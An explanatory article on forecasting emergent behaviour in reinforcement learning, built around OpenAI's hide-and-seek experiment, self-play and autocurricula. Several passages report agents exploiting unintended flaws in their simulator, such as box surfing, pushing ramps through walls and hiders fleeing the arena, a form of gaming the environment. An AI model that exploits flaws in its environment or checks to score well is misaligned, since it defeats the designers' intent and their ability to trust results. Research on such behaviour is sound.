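# Can emergent behaviour in reinforcement learning be predicted? Hide-and-seek, self-play and the forecasting of AI capabilities

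## Self-play, simple rewards and what a prediction must specify

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score under a rule written by people. The method has produced programs that play backgammon, chess and Go at least as well as the best humans. It sometimes also produces behaviour that is not written into the scoring rule or the code, which researchers call emergent behaviour. In the best-known case, from the AI company OpenAI in 2019, simulated players in a game of hide-and-seek learned to ride around the arena on top of boxes, which surprised the team that had built the game. Whether anyone could have predicted this depends partly on how such programs learn and partly on how detailed the prediction must be.

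### Learning from reward

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the view from a camera or the position of the pieces on a board, picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most current systems it is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training gradually adjusts those numbers so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

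What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which later rewards count for less:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward for the current step, *r*₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks.

A robot in a maze might receive a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives figures that fit this case. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, reaching the exit after 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, and reaching it after 17 steps is worth about 0.84. Training therefore pushes the robot towards the shorter route, even though the reward at the exit is always 1 and the code contains no instruction to hurry. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward would count, so the robot would have no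 reason to prefer any direction until it was next to the exit.

The robot's hurrying is a small example of emergent behaviour that simple arithmetic could have predicted. Its route can be harder to predict. If two routes both take 15 steps, their returns are equal, and chance events in training determine which one the robot ends up using. If the maze's designer left a gap in a wall by mistake, the shortest route may run through it. An environment's strategy space is the set of all ways of playing that its rules and physics allow, including those the designer missed.

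### Opponents that learn

A maze stays the same while a robot learns, but an opponent may change. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out that an opponent with fixed habits, even random ones, is just part of the environment, so single-agent methods suffice. If the opponent also learns, the guarantees behind those methods no longer hold.

*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses rock-paper-scissors to illustrate non-stationarity, in which a winning policy can start to lose as the other agent learns, even though the rules stay the same. One agent starts out preferring paper, so the other shifts to scissors. The first agent then learns from that history of scissors and changes its own policy, and the process can go on indefinitely.

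*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard game theory definitions for where such a chase might lead. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent's strategy. Against someone who always plays rock, for example, the best response is paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, playing each move a third of the time.

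Self-play means training an agent against copies or past versions of itself. In chess, as Murphy explains, one policy can play both sides. When it is Black's turn, the program swaps the two players' positions in the board description and uses the same network to choose a move. The opponent is then part of each side's environment, so ordinary single-agent training works. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program at IBM learned by playing older versions of itself, and after more than a million games its moves rivalled those of the best human players, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

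Whether self-play converges depends on the game. Murphy writes that it has been proved to converge to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players take turns, and both see everything. In poker, or in games where the players' interests only partly conflict, self-play can keep cycling through the same strategies. This happens in rock-paper-scissors because paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, and rock beats scissors, so no strategy beats all the others.

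One old remedy is fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. In two-player zero-sum games with a finite number of moves, the players' average behaviour then approaches an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a forecaster could therefore say with some confidence that rock will come up about a third of the time in the long run, but could not say what a player will throw in round ten thousand without running the whole process. The theory is much less useful for forecasting chess, because it doesn't describe the equilibrium that play approaches, and Zhang and colleagues note that computing an equilibrium is generally intractable in complex games.

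### The autocurriculum

In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks, often ordered from easy to hard, that a researcher arranges to help a program learn. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) gave the name autocurriculum to a sequence of challenges that a group of learners generates itself, without a researcher arranging it. Each learner adapts to the others and, by adapting, changes the challenges they face.

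Their illustration starts from a solitaire game in which one player places black stones on a board of 19 by 19 points and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, turns this into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The board and the aim are the same, so all the extra difficulty comes from the opponent.

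Leibo and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind had a practical motive. An agent on its own can only become as clever as its environment demands, so researchers who want cleverer agents have to keep building richer environments by hand, which is slow. The team calls this the "problem problem". They suggest that evolution avoided it because each species is part of the environment of the others. Early photosynthesising organisms filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which allowed many later organisms that depend on it to evolve. Predators and prey drive each other to adapt in what biologists call an arms race. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Leibo wondered whether the whole history of life is a process of self-play. Bowen Baker of the hide-and-seek team was more careful in the same article, saying that the project was not doing evolution, though some patterns looked analogous.

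For prediction, the more useful part of the argument is its distinction between a strategy and its implementation. Blocking a doorway is a strategy, and pushing a particular box across the floor into the gap is one implementation of it, a long string of small movements that the agent has to learn separately. Each time one side changes its strategy, the other side's best response changes, and so do the movements it must learn. Game theory can help analyse strategies, but the implementation depends on the friction of the floor and the width of the door, so a forecaster who works only from the rules of the game will miss it.

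The same mechanism explains how competing agents can escape mediocre habits. An agent alone may settle into such a habit because every small departure from it scores worse. Under competition, the habit earns less reward once the opponent has adjusted, so the agent moves on to new behaviour by following its reward. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". Self-play helps because it always supplies an opponent that is neither too strong nor too weak.

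An autocurriculum may stop producing anything new. In rock-paper-scissors, it repeats the same three challenges forever. Forgetting can have the same effect in richer games, because strategies that had died out can return if an agent loses the ability to beat its own older versions. Successful self-play systems therefore usually train against a varied stock of past opponents. Leibo and colleagues expect the process to approach an equilibrium in games with few possible strategies. They think it does seem able to keep producing novelties in Go and chess, but they leave open whether autocurricula in general yield diverse enough challenges. In their position paper, they argue from biology, economics and existing systems without running a new experiment. They give a reason to expect some succession of strategies when agents compete, but no method for working out which strategies will appear or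 how many.

### Two meanings of "self-supervised" and two of "emergent"

Papers on these systems use a couple of terms in more than one sense, and the sense used affects what a result can show.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), the hide-and-seek paper, describes a "self-supervised autocurriculum". People still wrote the game's reward. The hiders get 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. But nobody wrote a reward for touching a box or a ramp. The curriculum is self-supervised in the sense that the agents' competition supplies those intermediate tasks.

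Other researchers use the term more strictly. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) apply it to agents that explore and learn with neither a reward function nor demonstrations to copy, and no opponent is required. In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024), a simulated robot arm is given only one example of the desired end state, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin. It learns from records of its own attempts which states tend to follow from which actions, and uses this to choose its actions. This is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning than it sounds. Liu and colleagues point out that when an environment has a finite set of distinct states, their objective is equivalent to a discounted reward of 1 for being in the goal state. They have removed the hand-written signal of progress towards the goal, but the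 agent still has an objective.

"Emergent" is the more troublesome word. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces it to the study of complex systems, where it describes wholes, such as ant colonies or market prices, that are hard to understand by looking at their parts. In this sense everything a neural network learns is emergent, including the robot's hurrying through its maze and the seekers' box-riding, because programmers specify only the network's structure and the training procedure.

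Since about 2021, language-model researchers have also used the word for abilities that appear abruptly as models grow. Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, whom CSET quotes, defined emergence as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale". An influential 2022 paper, mainly by researchers then at Google, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and said such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. The maze example does not depend on network size, and box riding appeared late in the training of agents whose network stayed the same size. Some results are emergent in both senses. Wang and colleagues found that a simulated humanoid with a 4-layer network falls or throws itself towards its target, while one with 16 layers walks there upright, and nobody had programmed either behaviour.

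The older sense of "emergent" leaves open whether anyone could have predicted the behaviour. CSET states explicitly that the word, as applied to neural networks, implies that prediction is difficult, not impossible. The newer sense includes unpredictability in its definition, so it is a poor starting point for asking whether emergent behaviour can be predicted.

### What a forecast has to name

Suppose a university opens a library on the far side of a lawn, and the paved path to it runs around the edge. Nobody plans a path across the grass, but everyone who walks to the library wants to get there sooner. A forecaster could make any of five predictions.

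| Target of the forecast | Forecast about the lawn | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The average walk will drop from six minutes to about four | It stays near six |
| Kind of strategy | People will cut across the grass | They keep to the paving |
| Exact strategy | The worn track will pass to the left of the oak | It passes to the right |
| Timing | The track will show by the end of October | The grass is still whole in November |
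| End point | After that track, no further shortcut will appear | Somebody finds a gap in the hedge |

Some aspects of emergent behaviour are easier to predict than others, and a forecaster who gets one right and another wrong has still predicted something. Predicting the end point is very demanding because it is a claim about the whole strategy space: the forecaster has to know that no further strategies are left to find. Quanta Magazine reports that the hide-and-seek team correctly expected the agents to build forts, but then believed that development was over when two more strategies were still to come.

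Success can be easier to predict than strategy, even when the experiment is the same each time. Liu and colleagues trained their robot arm repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run. The method solved the tasks they set, so a forecast of success would have been correct. But in one run the arm learned to push and flick the block towards its goal, in another it learned to pick the block up gently, and in others its technique depended on where the block started. A forecast of the exact strategy from the task description alone would have been little better than a guess.

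That work also helps to separate prediction from explanation after the fact and from reproducibility, which people often mistake for it. Liu and colleagues give reasons to expect their method to do badly, because until the arm first reaches the goal, its estimates of how to get there should be worthless, and nothing in the method pushes it to explore. That prediction was wrong, and they say they still lack a clear theoretical account of why the method works. Yet the result is reproducible, so anyone who has read the paper can forecast that the next run will probably succeed. That forecast rests on precedent, which is useful for repeating an experiment but may not help to predict the result of one that nobody has tried.

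In other cases, researchers have a good explanation but still no prediction. Researchers at Stanford argued in 2023 that sudden jumps in language models' abilities are partly a product of all-or-nothing scoring, and supported this with smoother measures from which one could derive the jumps. As CSET observes, they devised those measures after other people had found the jumps, and it is unresolved whether the approach works in advance.

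A research team's surprise at a behaviour is evidence that nobody on the team predicted it. Showing that nobody could have predicted it requires at least a serious attempt that failed, made with the information available before training. A convincing explanation doesn't show that the behaviour was foreseeable, because the person explaining already knows which detail of the environment to look at. The rule that made box riding possible was in the hide-and-seek code before the first game, but a forecaster would have had to pick it out from everything else the code allowed and work out that agents would learn to exploit it over hundreds of millions of games.

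## The hide-and-seek experiment and what its designers expected

Baker and colleagues set their game in a square arena inside a physics simulator, a program that computes how solid objects push, slide and topple. The arena contains loose boxes and ramps, as well as immovable walls and rooms that the program lays out at random for each game. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers.

### The rules of the game

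An agent can move in any direction across the floor, turn, grab a nearby object to move it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. In the paper both teams can lock objects, although Quanta Magazine describes only the hiders as able to do so. Agents can see only what is in front of them with nothing in the way. According to OpenAI's account of the experiment, they receive this view as data about each object, with everything out of sight blanked out, rather than as a camera image.

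Each game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 (40 per cent), the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider earns +1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if any hider is seen, and every seeker earns the opposite. Over a game, these rewards add up to between −144 and +144 for each player. Players are also penalised for straying too far outside the play area.

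### Training

The agents began with aimless movements and improved by self-play. Hiders and seekers all ran on copies of one neural network, but each agent acted on its own observations and memory of the game. They learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI had already used for OpenAI Five, its team of agents for the video game Dota 2, and for Dactyl, a robot hand.

PPO works in rounds. The agents play a batch of games, and a second network, the critic, estimates at each step how much reward is still to come. If a game went better after an action than the critic had estimated, the action has a positive advantage, *A*, and training makes it more likely in similar situations. If the game went worse, *A* is negative and the action becomes less likely. One batch of games is a noisy guide, so PPO limits how far the policy can profit from moving in any one direction before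 the agents play again. For each action, training tries to maximise

min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* )

Here ρ (rho) is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" replaces any value outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. If ε (epsilon) is 0.2, a common choice, and the agents took a useful action 10 per cent of the time, raising that probability above 12 per cent does not improve the training objective until the agents have played new games.

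The agents therefore change their behaviour gradually, starting from what they already do. A strategy that adds one small step to a familiar habit can spread quickly, but the agents may have to play for a very long time before they chance on one that needs several unfamiliar moves in a row and gives no reward until the last.

The agents finished nearly 500 million games within five days, with about 4,000 games running in parallel, according to Benson's Inverse article *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*. That works out at about three and a half seconds per game.

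### Six strategies

The first strategy involved no objects at all: the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away.

After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts. They dragged boxes together or against existing walls, locked them and waited inside. They often shared the work.

About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use the ramps. A seeker would push a ramp against the fort, run up it and drop over the wall.

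The hiders needed only another 10 million games to learn a defence. During the preparation phase, they took the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where they would build, and locked them there. They could already drag and lock boxes, which may be why they learned this so fast.

No further strategy appeared for roughly 270 million games. At about 380 million, the seekers began what the team called box surfing. The boxes are too tall to climb directly, but a seeker can still walk up a ramp that has been locked in place. The seeker drags a box to the locked ramp at the edge of the arena, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box, rides it to the fort and jumps in.

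In response, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building their fort, so that the seekers had nothing left to ride. Quanta Magazine reports that this last strategy, surf defence, emerged after 458 million games.

The counts are approximate. The intervals above put ramp defence at 110 million games, but elsewhere in the paper Baker and colleagues give 132.3 million for their default set-up. Quanta Magazine puts box surfing at almost 390 million instead of 380 million. The order is the same in both accounts and could hardly have been different, because seekers have no use for a ramp until there is a fort to climb into, and hiders have no reason to lock ramps away until seekers climb them. Anyone who had listed the six strategies beforehand could have predicted their order with little extra effort.

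### How a seeker can ride a box

A person cannot cross a room by standing on a crate and pulling at its edges, because the person and the crate only pull on each other. Walking works because the foot pushes back against the ground and the ground pushes the walker forward.

Baker and colleagues explain that a simulated agent moves by applying a force to its own body, whether or not it is touching the ground. The game's code also lets an agent grab an object that is close enough, wherever the agent is standing, and grabbing ties the two together. An agent on top of a box can therefore grab the box and push itself forward, and the box moves with it.

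Neither rule looks odd on its own. Applying a force directly is an easy way to move a simulated body, and a rigid link is an easy way to imitate a grip. The rules cause trouble when an agent uses both at once while standing somewhere the designers did not expect.

The simulator allowed some physically impossible moves, although Quanta Magazine describes it as ruling out real-world impossibilities such as walking through walls. Box surfing was one such move, and Benson reports that agents also learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer walls at certain angles. Baker and colleagues count surfing among the six stages of increasingly sophisticated tool use, but their discussion also lists it among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment, along with hiders running out of the arena while shielding themselves with a box. Both descriptions are fair, but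 the second is more useful to a forecaster because software testers have methods for finding inaccuracies, while nobody has a method for listing clever ideas.

### The designers' expectations

No published account contains a forecast that the team wrote down before training. The evidence of what they expected is one sentence in the paper about when they thought development had finished, and what the researchers told journalists once they knew the results. People who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it, so the researchers' accounts of correct predictions deserve a little less trust than their accounts of failed ones, which they had no reason to invent.

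| Target of the forecast | What the designers expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score | No published forecast | The advantage shifted between the teams as new strategies appeared |
| Kind of strategy | Hiding, chasing and forts; ramp use and ramp defence did not surprise them | All of these appeared, followed by box surfing and surf defence |
| Exact strategy | No published forecast in this much detail | Among other things, seekers rode boxes from locked ramps to the forts |
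| Timing | No published forecast | New strategies at about 25, 100, 110, 380 and 458 million games |
| End point | Ramp defence | Two more strategies followed |

The designers anticipated the kinds of strategy rather well. Quanta Magazine reports that they had predicted the hiding, the chasing and the forts, and that none of the first four strategies surprised them. Being unsurprised by the use of ramps is less impressive than having predicted it, but predicting it would not have been difficult. A forecaster could have worked out all four strategies from the rules of the game and what boxes and ramps do in ordinary life. A box blocks the view, a ramp leads over a wall, and a ramp at the far end of the field doesn't help anyone attack a fort. The forts were even easier to predict because the seekers cannot unlock what the hiders have locked.

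Box surfing depends on the simulated boxes behaving differently from real ones. Bowen Baker told Benson that the team was "probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge", and he told Quanta Magazine that they had not expected it. The sixth strategy, locking the boxes, is the obvious reply once someone knows that seekers can ride unlocked ones, and the hiders had already locked the ramps. So although two strategies emerged after the designers thought the agents had finished, the only idea the designers had missed was box surfing.

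The ramps had been the seekers' only way into a closed fort, so once the hiders had locked them at the edge of the arena, it was reasonable to expect that the seekers would have no reply. Baker and colleagues write that they "originally believed this would be the final stage". They were wrong because a locked ramp can still be climbed, and the boxes the hiders had left loose could carry a seeker from the edge to the fort.

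Almost no one could have predicted when each new strategy would appear. The waits between one strategy and the next were about 75 million, 10 million, 270 million and 78 million games, with no trend to extend. When ramp defence appeared, the longest wait so far had been 75 million games. A cautious observer might then have allowed twice that, seen nothing new by 260 million games, and concluded that the agents would develop no more strategies, although the first seeker would surf after another 120 million games.

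### Whether anyone could have predicted box surfing

One argument for calling box surfing unpredictable is that the game's designers missed it. They knew the code better than anyone and had already watched the agents find four strategies, so if they couldn't predict it, it is hard to name anyone who could have.

However, the designers did not even know that the game allowed surfing, so they had not considered whether the agents would learn it. OpenAI writes that the agents found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported". No training is needed to find out whether a game allows a move. In a few minutes, a tester could place an agent on top of a box, make it grab the box and push, and watch what happens.

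The agents have only a few kinds of action and a few kinds of place to stand, so a tester could find this move by trying every combination. The tester would push, turn, grab and lock from the floor, from a ramp and from the top of a box, which includes grabbing a box while standing on it. These tests would probably turn up harmless oddities as well, and the tester would have to judge which of them could win games. In this case the judgement is easy, because a seeker that can travel at the height of the walls can see over them.

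None of the published accounts describes such a check, which was the most direct method available, or any other organised attempt to list what the environment allowed before training began. The case for calling box surfing unpredictable needs evidence that someone tried to predict it and failed, and these accounts don't provide any.

Whether the agents would find surfing was much harder to predict from the rules than whether surfing was possible. A surfing seeker has to fetch a box, take it away from the hiders to a distant ramp, climb the ramp, cross onto the box, grab it and ride it, and it earns little for any of this until it sees a hider. The amount of training matters too. In the main experiment, surfing did not appear within the first 300 million games, although the rules allowed it. OpenAI also reports that when the program learned from smaller batches of experience (8,000 or 16,000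 instead of 32,000 or more), the agents did not even reach ramp defence in the number of games it allowed them.

Baker and colleagues plot three independent training runs, each with its own random seed, and all three pass through the same stages. This supports the case for predictability, because if the strategies had differed from run to run, a forecaster could at best have given odds on them. The rules and the training method together seem to determine the strategies fairly well. Three runs is a small sample, though. Even if each run had only a 37 per cent chance of reaching box surfing, all three would reach it about one time in twenty. The runs also used the same software, so they don't show whether box surfing would have emerged in another team's version of hide-and-seek. It would not have emerged in a version where agents needed their feet on the floor to move.

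Experience supported a vaguer forecast. OpenAI remarks in the same account that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics in ways its builders did not intend. People who believed this before the experiment could have predicted that the agents would find some exploit, though not which one. Such a forecast is too vague to help anyone design a better fort, but it should have made them slower to conclude, after seeing four sensible strategies, that the agents had nothing left to find.

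### Why the score did not show the new skill

Watching the reward in hide-and-seek did not reliably show when a new strategy had emerged. In a footnote, Baker and colleagues report that the hiders' reward kept falling even after the hiders had discovered surf defence. The likely reason, they write, is that teams of only one or two hiders often don't have enough time to lock every box. Surf defence works well for a team that can carry it out in 96 steps, but the reward curve averages over teams of all sizes. Somebody looking only at the curve would have wrongly concluded that the hiders had no defence against surfing.

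The reward curve can also stay flat while agents improve. One team's gain is the other's loss, so the curve is flat both when the teams improve equally and when neither is learning anything. OpenAI gives this as a reason why reward is an insufficient measure of progress when agents compete. Rating systems such as Elo, which chess federations use to rank players, can show whether today's agents beat last week's, but not whether they win with a new strategy or an improved version of an old one.

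The team therefore also tracked what happened to the objects, such as how far boxes and ramps moved during a game and how many of them the agents locked. These numbers change when the strategy changes, so the count of locked ramps rises when hiders start locking ramps during the preparation phase. But OpenAI admits that such measures can be ambiguous, since the distance a box travelled doesn't show which way it went, and that designing good ones will become difficult and costly as environments grow. Somebody also has to guess what to measure, and a person who has never imagined box surfing is unlikely to plot how often a seeker moves while standing on a box.

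The hide-and-seek results weaken the common idea that learned behaviour can be forecast by extending the performance curve. The curve did not reliably show even the strategies that the agents were already using. Watching the games, live or recorded, was a better guide.

### How other researchers reacted

The experiment impressed some people outside the team. Danny Lange, then vice president of AI at the video game company Unity Technologies, told Quanta Magazine that the agents' use of tools was incredible for an AI system, and wondered whether such agents would invent a ladder.

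Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI firm Nnaisense, was sceptical of the experiment's usefulness. He said it was nice to know that this was possible, but asked, "does it surprise us after Dota and StarCraft?" In both video games, agents trained by competition had recently beaten strong human players with strategies of their own. He also saw no groundbreaking methods in the work, and OpenAI had indeed taken the algorithm and training software from its earlier projects. Igor Mordatch, one of the hide-and-seek researchers, thought the new experiment differed from those games because its agents could keep developing and made their own tools instead of just learning to win.

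Jaśkowski's objection amounts to a claim that anyone who had followed the field should have expected competing agents to develop strategies nobody had taught them. At that level of detail he was probably right, though he said so after seeing the result. His precedents don't support more specific predictions. Someone who knew StarCraft thoroughly still couldn't have predicted that seekers would ride on boxes, because that depended on how one team chose to program movement and gripping.

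Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether work like this aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them the ability of humans and higher animals to solve problems in situations they have never met. If it only fits them to a niche, the six strategies are specific to one arena, and a forecaster cannot assume that agents that learned to build forts there will build anything elsewhere. OpenAI tested whether the skills carried over to other tasks and got mixed results. Baker told Quanta Magazine that he believed the agents were very far from anything that people would consider intelligent or sentient.

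*Ready or Not*, an item in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, drew attention to how much experience the agents needed. Agents that need 480 million rounds can only learn in simulation. At one minute a round, playing that many games in a real room, one after another, would take about 900 years. The number of rounds also limits the simplest way to forecast what agents will do, which is to run the training and look. In a fast simulator this takes less than a week, so being unable to predict the sixth strategy matters little, but the method is useless outside a simulator.

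### A second forecast about the end point

After being wrong about ramp defence, Baker and colleagues made another prediction of the same type. They acknowledge that the strategy space of their environment is inherently bounded and that agents will probably not get beyond the six strategies unless someone changes the game. OpenAI's account of the same experiment makes a much bolder suggestion, that competition between agents may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behaviour. The two claims are compatible because OpenAI's suggestion depends on richer environments than the current game.

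The published training runs do little to test it. If surf defence appeared at 458 million games, as Quanta Magazine reports, and the agents played nearly 500 million in all, by Benson's account, they had about 40 million games to find a seventh strategy. Box surfing took almost seven times as long to appear after ramp defence, so a run stopped 40 million games after ramp defence would have shown no sign of surfing either.

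The limits on what agents can do in the arena support the claim better. Agents can move and lock objects, but they cannot make new ones or fasten two together, so they cannot build Lange's ladder. When a full team of hiders has locked every box and every ramp, the seekers have nothing left to move. This argument is stronger than the one about ramp defence, which left boxes that seekers could still move. But it has the same weakness, because it assumes that the designers now know everything their simulator allows, even though the same simulator let ramps leave the arena through a solid wall.

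## How changes to the game changed what emerged

Baker and colleagues expected their agents to develop no more than six strategies unless someone changed the game. They changed it many times and reported the results in the appendices to their paper. Anyone who understands why forts and ramps appear in the standard game should be able to predict what will happen when the walls are removed, or when the hiders have food to guard.

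### Walls, teams and boxes

For each standard game, the program randomly picks the team sizes, the number and shape of the boxes, the starting positions and the layout of the walls. Baker and colleagues removed this variation step by step and counted how many of the six stages still appeared.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shape | Starting positions | Walls | What emerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
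| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 stages |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 stages |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 stages |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 | Random | Random | None | 4 stages |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | Random | Random | None | 2 stages; hiders flee, carrying boxes as shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 stages; hiders flee, carrying boxes as shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 stages |

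Baker and colleagues conclude that randomness helps strategies to emerge, but their table supports a narrower claim. With walls, the number of stages stayed the same regardless of the size of the teams or the number and shape of the boxes. Removing the walls changed the number of stages, but it took away useful building material as well as randomness. A hider in a room with one door needs only one box to shut itself in. On an open floor, it has to bring several boxes together before it is hidden from every side, and a partly built fort earns very little reward. This is probably why team size mattered only when there were no walls, since three hiders can fetch three boxes at once.

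The effect of team size therefore depended on whether the arena had walls. Someone who had tested it only with walls would have wrongly concluded that team size didn't matter on the open floor either.

Another variant was easier to foresee. It used a simpler arena with one room in the corner, two boxes and one ramp, and the agents could lock boxes but not ramps. The same strategies appeared up to and including ramp defence, except that the hiders now pulled the ramp into the room before blocking the doors. A forecaster who knew the standard game could have predicted this, because the hiders still needed to keep the ramp from the seekers and could no longer lock it.

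The fleeing hiders had appeared before, in an early version of the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases in which AI systems surprised researchers, reports that the first builds of hide-and-seek had no boundary. The hiders grabbed a wall, ran backwards for ever while holding it between themselves and the seekers, and always won. The hide-and-seek team then enclosed the play area and added a penalty for leaving it. The rules alone would have been enough to predict that the hiders would flee. On an endless floor, a hider with a head start and a movable wall has no reason to stop, and the seekers have no counter-strategy that could start an arms race.

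The published game's rules are simple, but the designers had already adjusted them after watching what agents did. This matters because people often cite the game as proof that simple rules produce complex behaviour.

### Settings that no player would notice

Some changes affected only the training, not the rules. With the default batch of 64,000 short chunks of play, the agents reached ramp defence, the fourth stage, in 34 hours. At 32,000 they needed only slightly more games, although training took longer. At 16,000 and 8,000 they never reached it. Someone extrapolating from the two larger batches would not have predicted this, because the number of games needed barely changed between them.

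Restricting the critic, the network that estimates future reward, had a similar effect. In the standard set-up, the critic receives information about the whole arena, including what is hidden from the agents. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to the agents' own view and kept the computing budget the same, the agents learned to use ramps but never to defend against them. The restricted critic has to estimate reward without information about, for example, a seeker behind a box, which presumably makes it harder to tell which actions helped. The critic is used only during training, so two laboratories could use identical rules and agents and still see different strategies if their critics differed.

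Other choices mainly changed how many games training took. Giving each agent its own lock, instead of one shared by the team, could drastically increase that number, and so could changing the minimum number of long boxes. Agents with separate networks still reached all six stages but also needed more games.

"Never" in these results means not within the time allowed. Box surfing took a very long time to appear in the main experiment, so a run that stalls at one stage may only be slow. These tests are better evidence of when a strategy appears than of whether it is possible, and nobody can forecast timing without knowing the training settings in some detail.

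### Food

Another set of variants added food. The simplest put five food pellets in the middle of the arena and gave the hiders extra points for eating them, but only while the whole team was out of sight. Baker and colleagues wanted to know whether this would change where the hiders built their forts, and it did. The hiders locked the ramps at the edge and built around the food, so the reward alone was enough to predict the fort's location.

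In the next version of the game, the food moved. A single pellet lay somewhere in a central square and, when a hider ate it, reappeared elsewhere in the square. To keep eating safely, the three hiders needed a fort large enough to enclose the whole square. When the square's side was a sixth of the arena's, they learned to build one after about 15 billion samples of experience. When it was a fifth, they needed 45 billion. When it was a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

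When the side of the square grew by 25 per cent, from a fifth to a quarter, the hiders settled on a different strategy, presumably because a small fort helps at once, while a large one helps only when it is nearly complete. More training might have changed this, but the hiders had little reason to give up a strategy that already kept them safe. A forecaster with only the two smaller squares to go on would have expected the large fort to take longer still. Extending those two points as a power law gives roughly 170 billion samples, but two points are a poor basis for any curve.

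The food-protection game gave the team its biggest surprise. Hiding no longer affected the score. Instead, for each food pellet that a seeker collected, every seeker gained 3 points and every hider lost 3. Fifty pellets lay scattered over a central square two thirds as wide as the arena. The two seekers could not move for the first 100 of the game's 200 steps, while the three hiders prepared with seven long boxes. After that, hiders also lost points for standing too close to the outer wall. In the last 60 steps the hiders could not move, so whatever they had built had to protect the food without their help.

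Baker and colleagues designed this game to encourage larger buildings, and they expected one large fort covering as much of the food as possible. Instead, after about 70 billion samples, the hiders had learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box without blocking its teammates' way out. The hiders also learned to use two boxes so that the seekers could not escape. The team called this behaviour "completely surprising".

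Trapping the seekers is better evidence of a failed forecast than box surfing, because the team had built the whole game around the behaviour it expected. Box surfing also needed a flaw in the simulated physics, whereas pushing an immobile person into a corner works in any ordinary room. To foresee the trapping, a forecaster had to ask what the boxes could most easily enclose. The food covered four ninths of the floor, the two seekers took up almost none of it, and the hiders scored the same whether the boxes enclosed the food or the seekers.

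That argument is easy to make in hindsight. Experience with the main game would not have helped much in predicting the trap, since the seekers cannot move during its preparation phase either and none of the six strategies involves pushing them. But the paper describes no attempt to list the ways hiders might keep seekers from food, so the team's surprise doesn't show that the trap was unpredictable.

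Once the team had seen the hiders trap the seekers in a corner, they could safely predict the same behaviour in similar games. It emerged under all three versions they tried of the penalty for standing near the wall, but the details and timing varied. Without the penalty, it emerged twice as fast, and one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers. With the penalty in force for the whole game, it took twice as long, and the hiders stood back from the wall and used a long box to push.

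### Curiosity instead of an opponent

Competition is only one way to get agents to do things that nobody rewards directly. Another is intrinsic motivation, in which the program rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. In the simplest form, which Baker and colleagues compared with hide-and-seek, the program counts how often the agent has been in each situation and pays

reward = 0.1 / √*N*

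where *N* is the number of visits so far. A new situation is worth 0.1 and one that the agent has visited 100 times is worth 0.01.

The agents' behaviour depended on which details the program used to tell one situation from another. When it tracked only the positions of the boxes, a lone agent moved around a great deal and kept shifting boxes. When it also tracked how each box was turned and how fast it was moving, the agent moved the boxes much less. Agents also moved the boxes much less when one to three of them played and the program tracked everything they could observe. This is probably because a slight nudge or a turn on the spot then counted as something new, which made novelty easy to find. A more complex method, which rewards agents for reaching states that a second network has not yet learned to recognise, did only slightly better.

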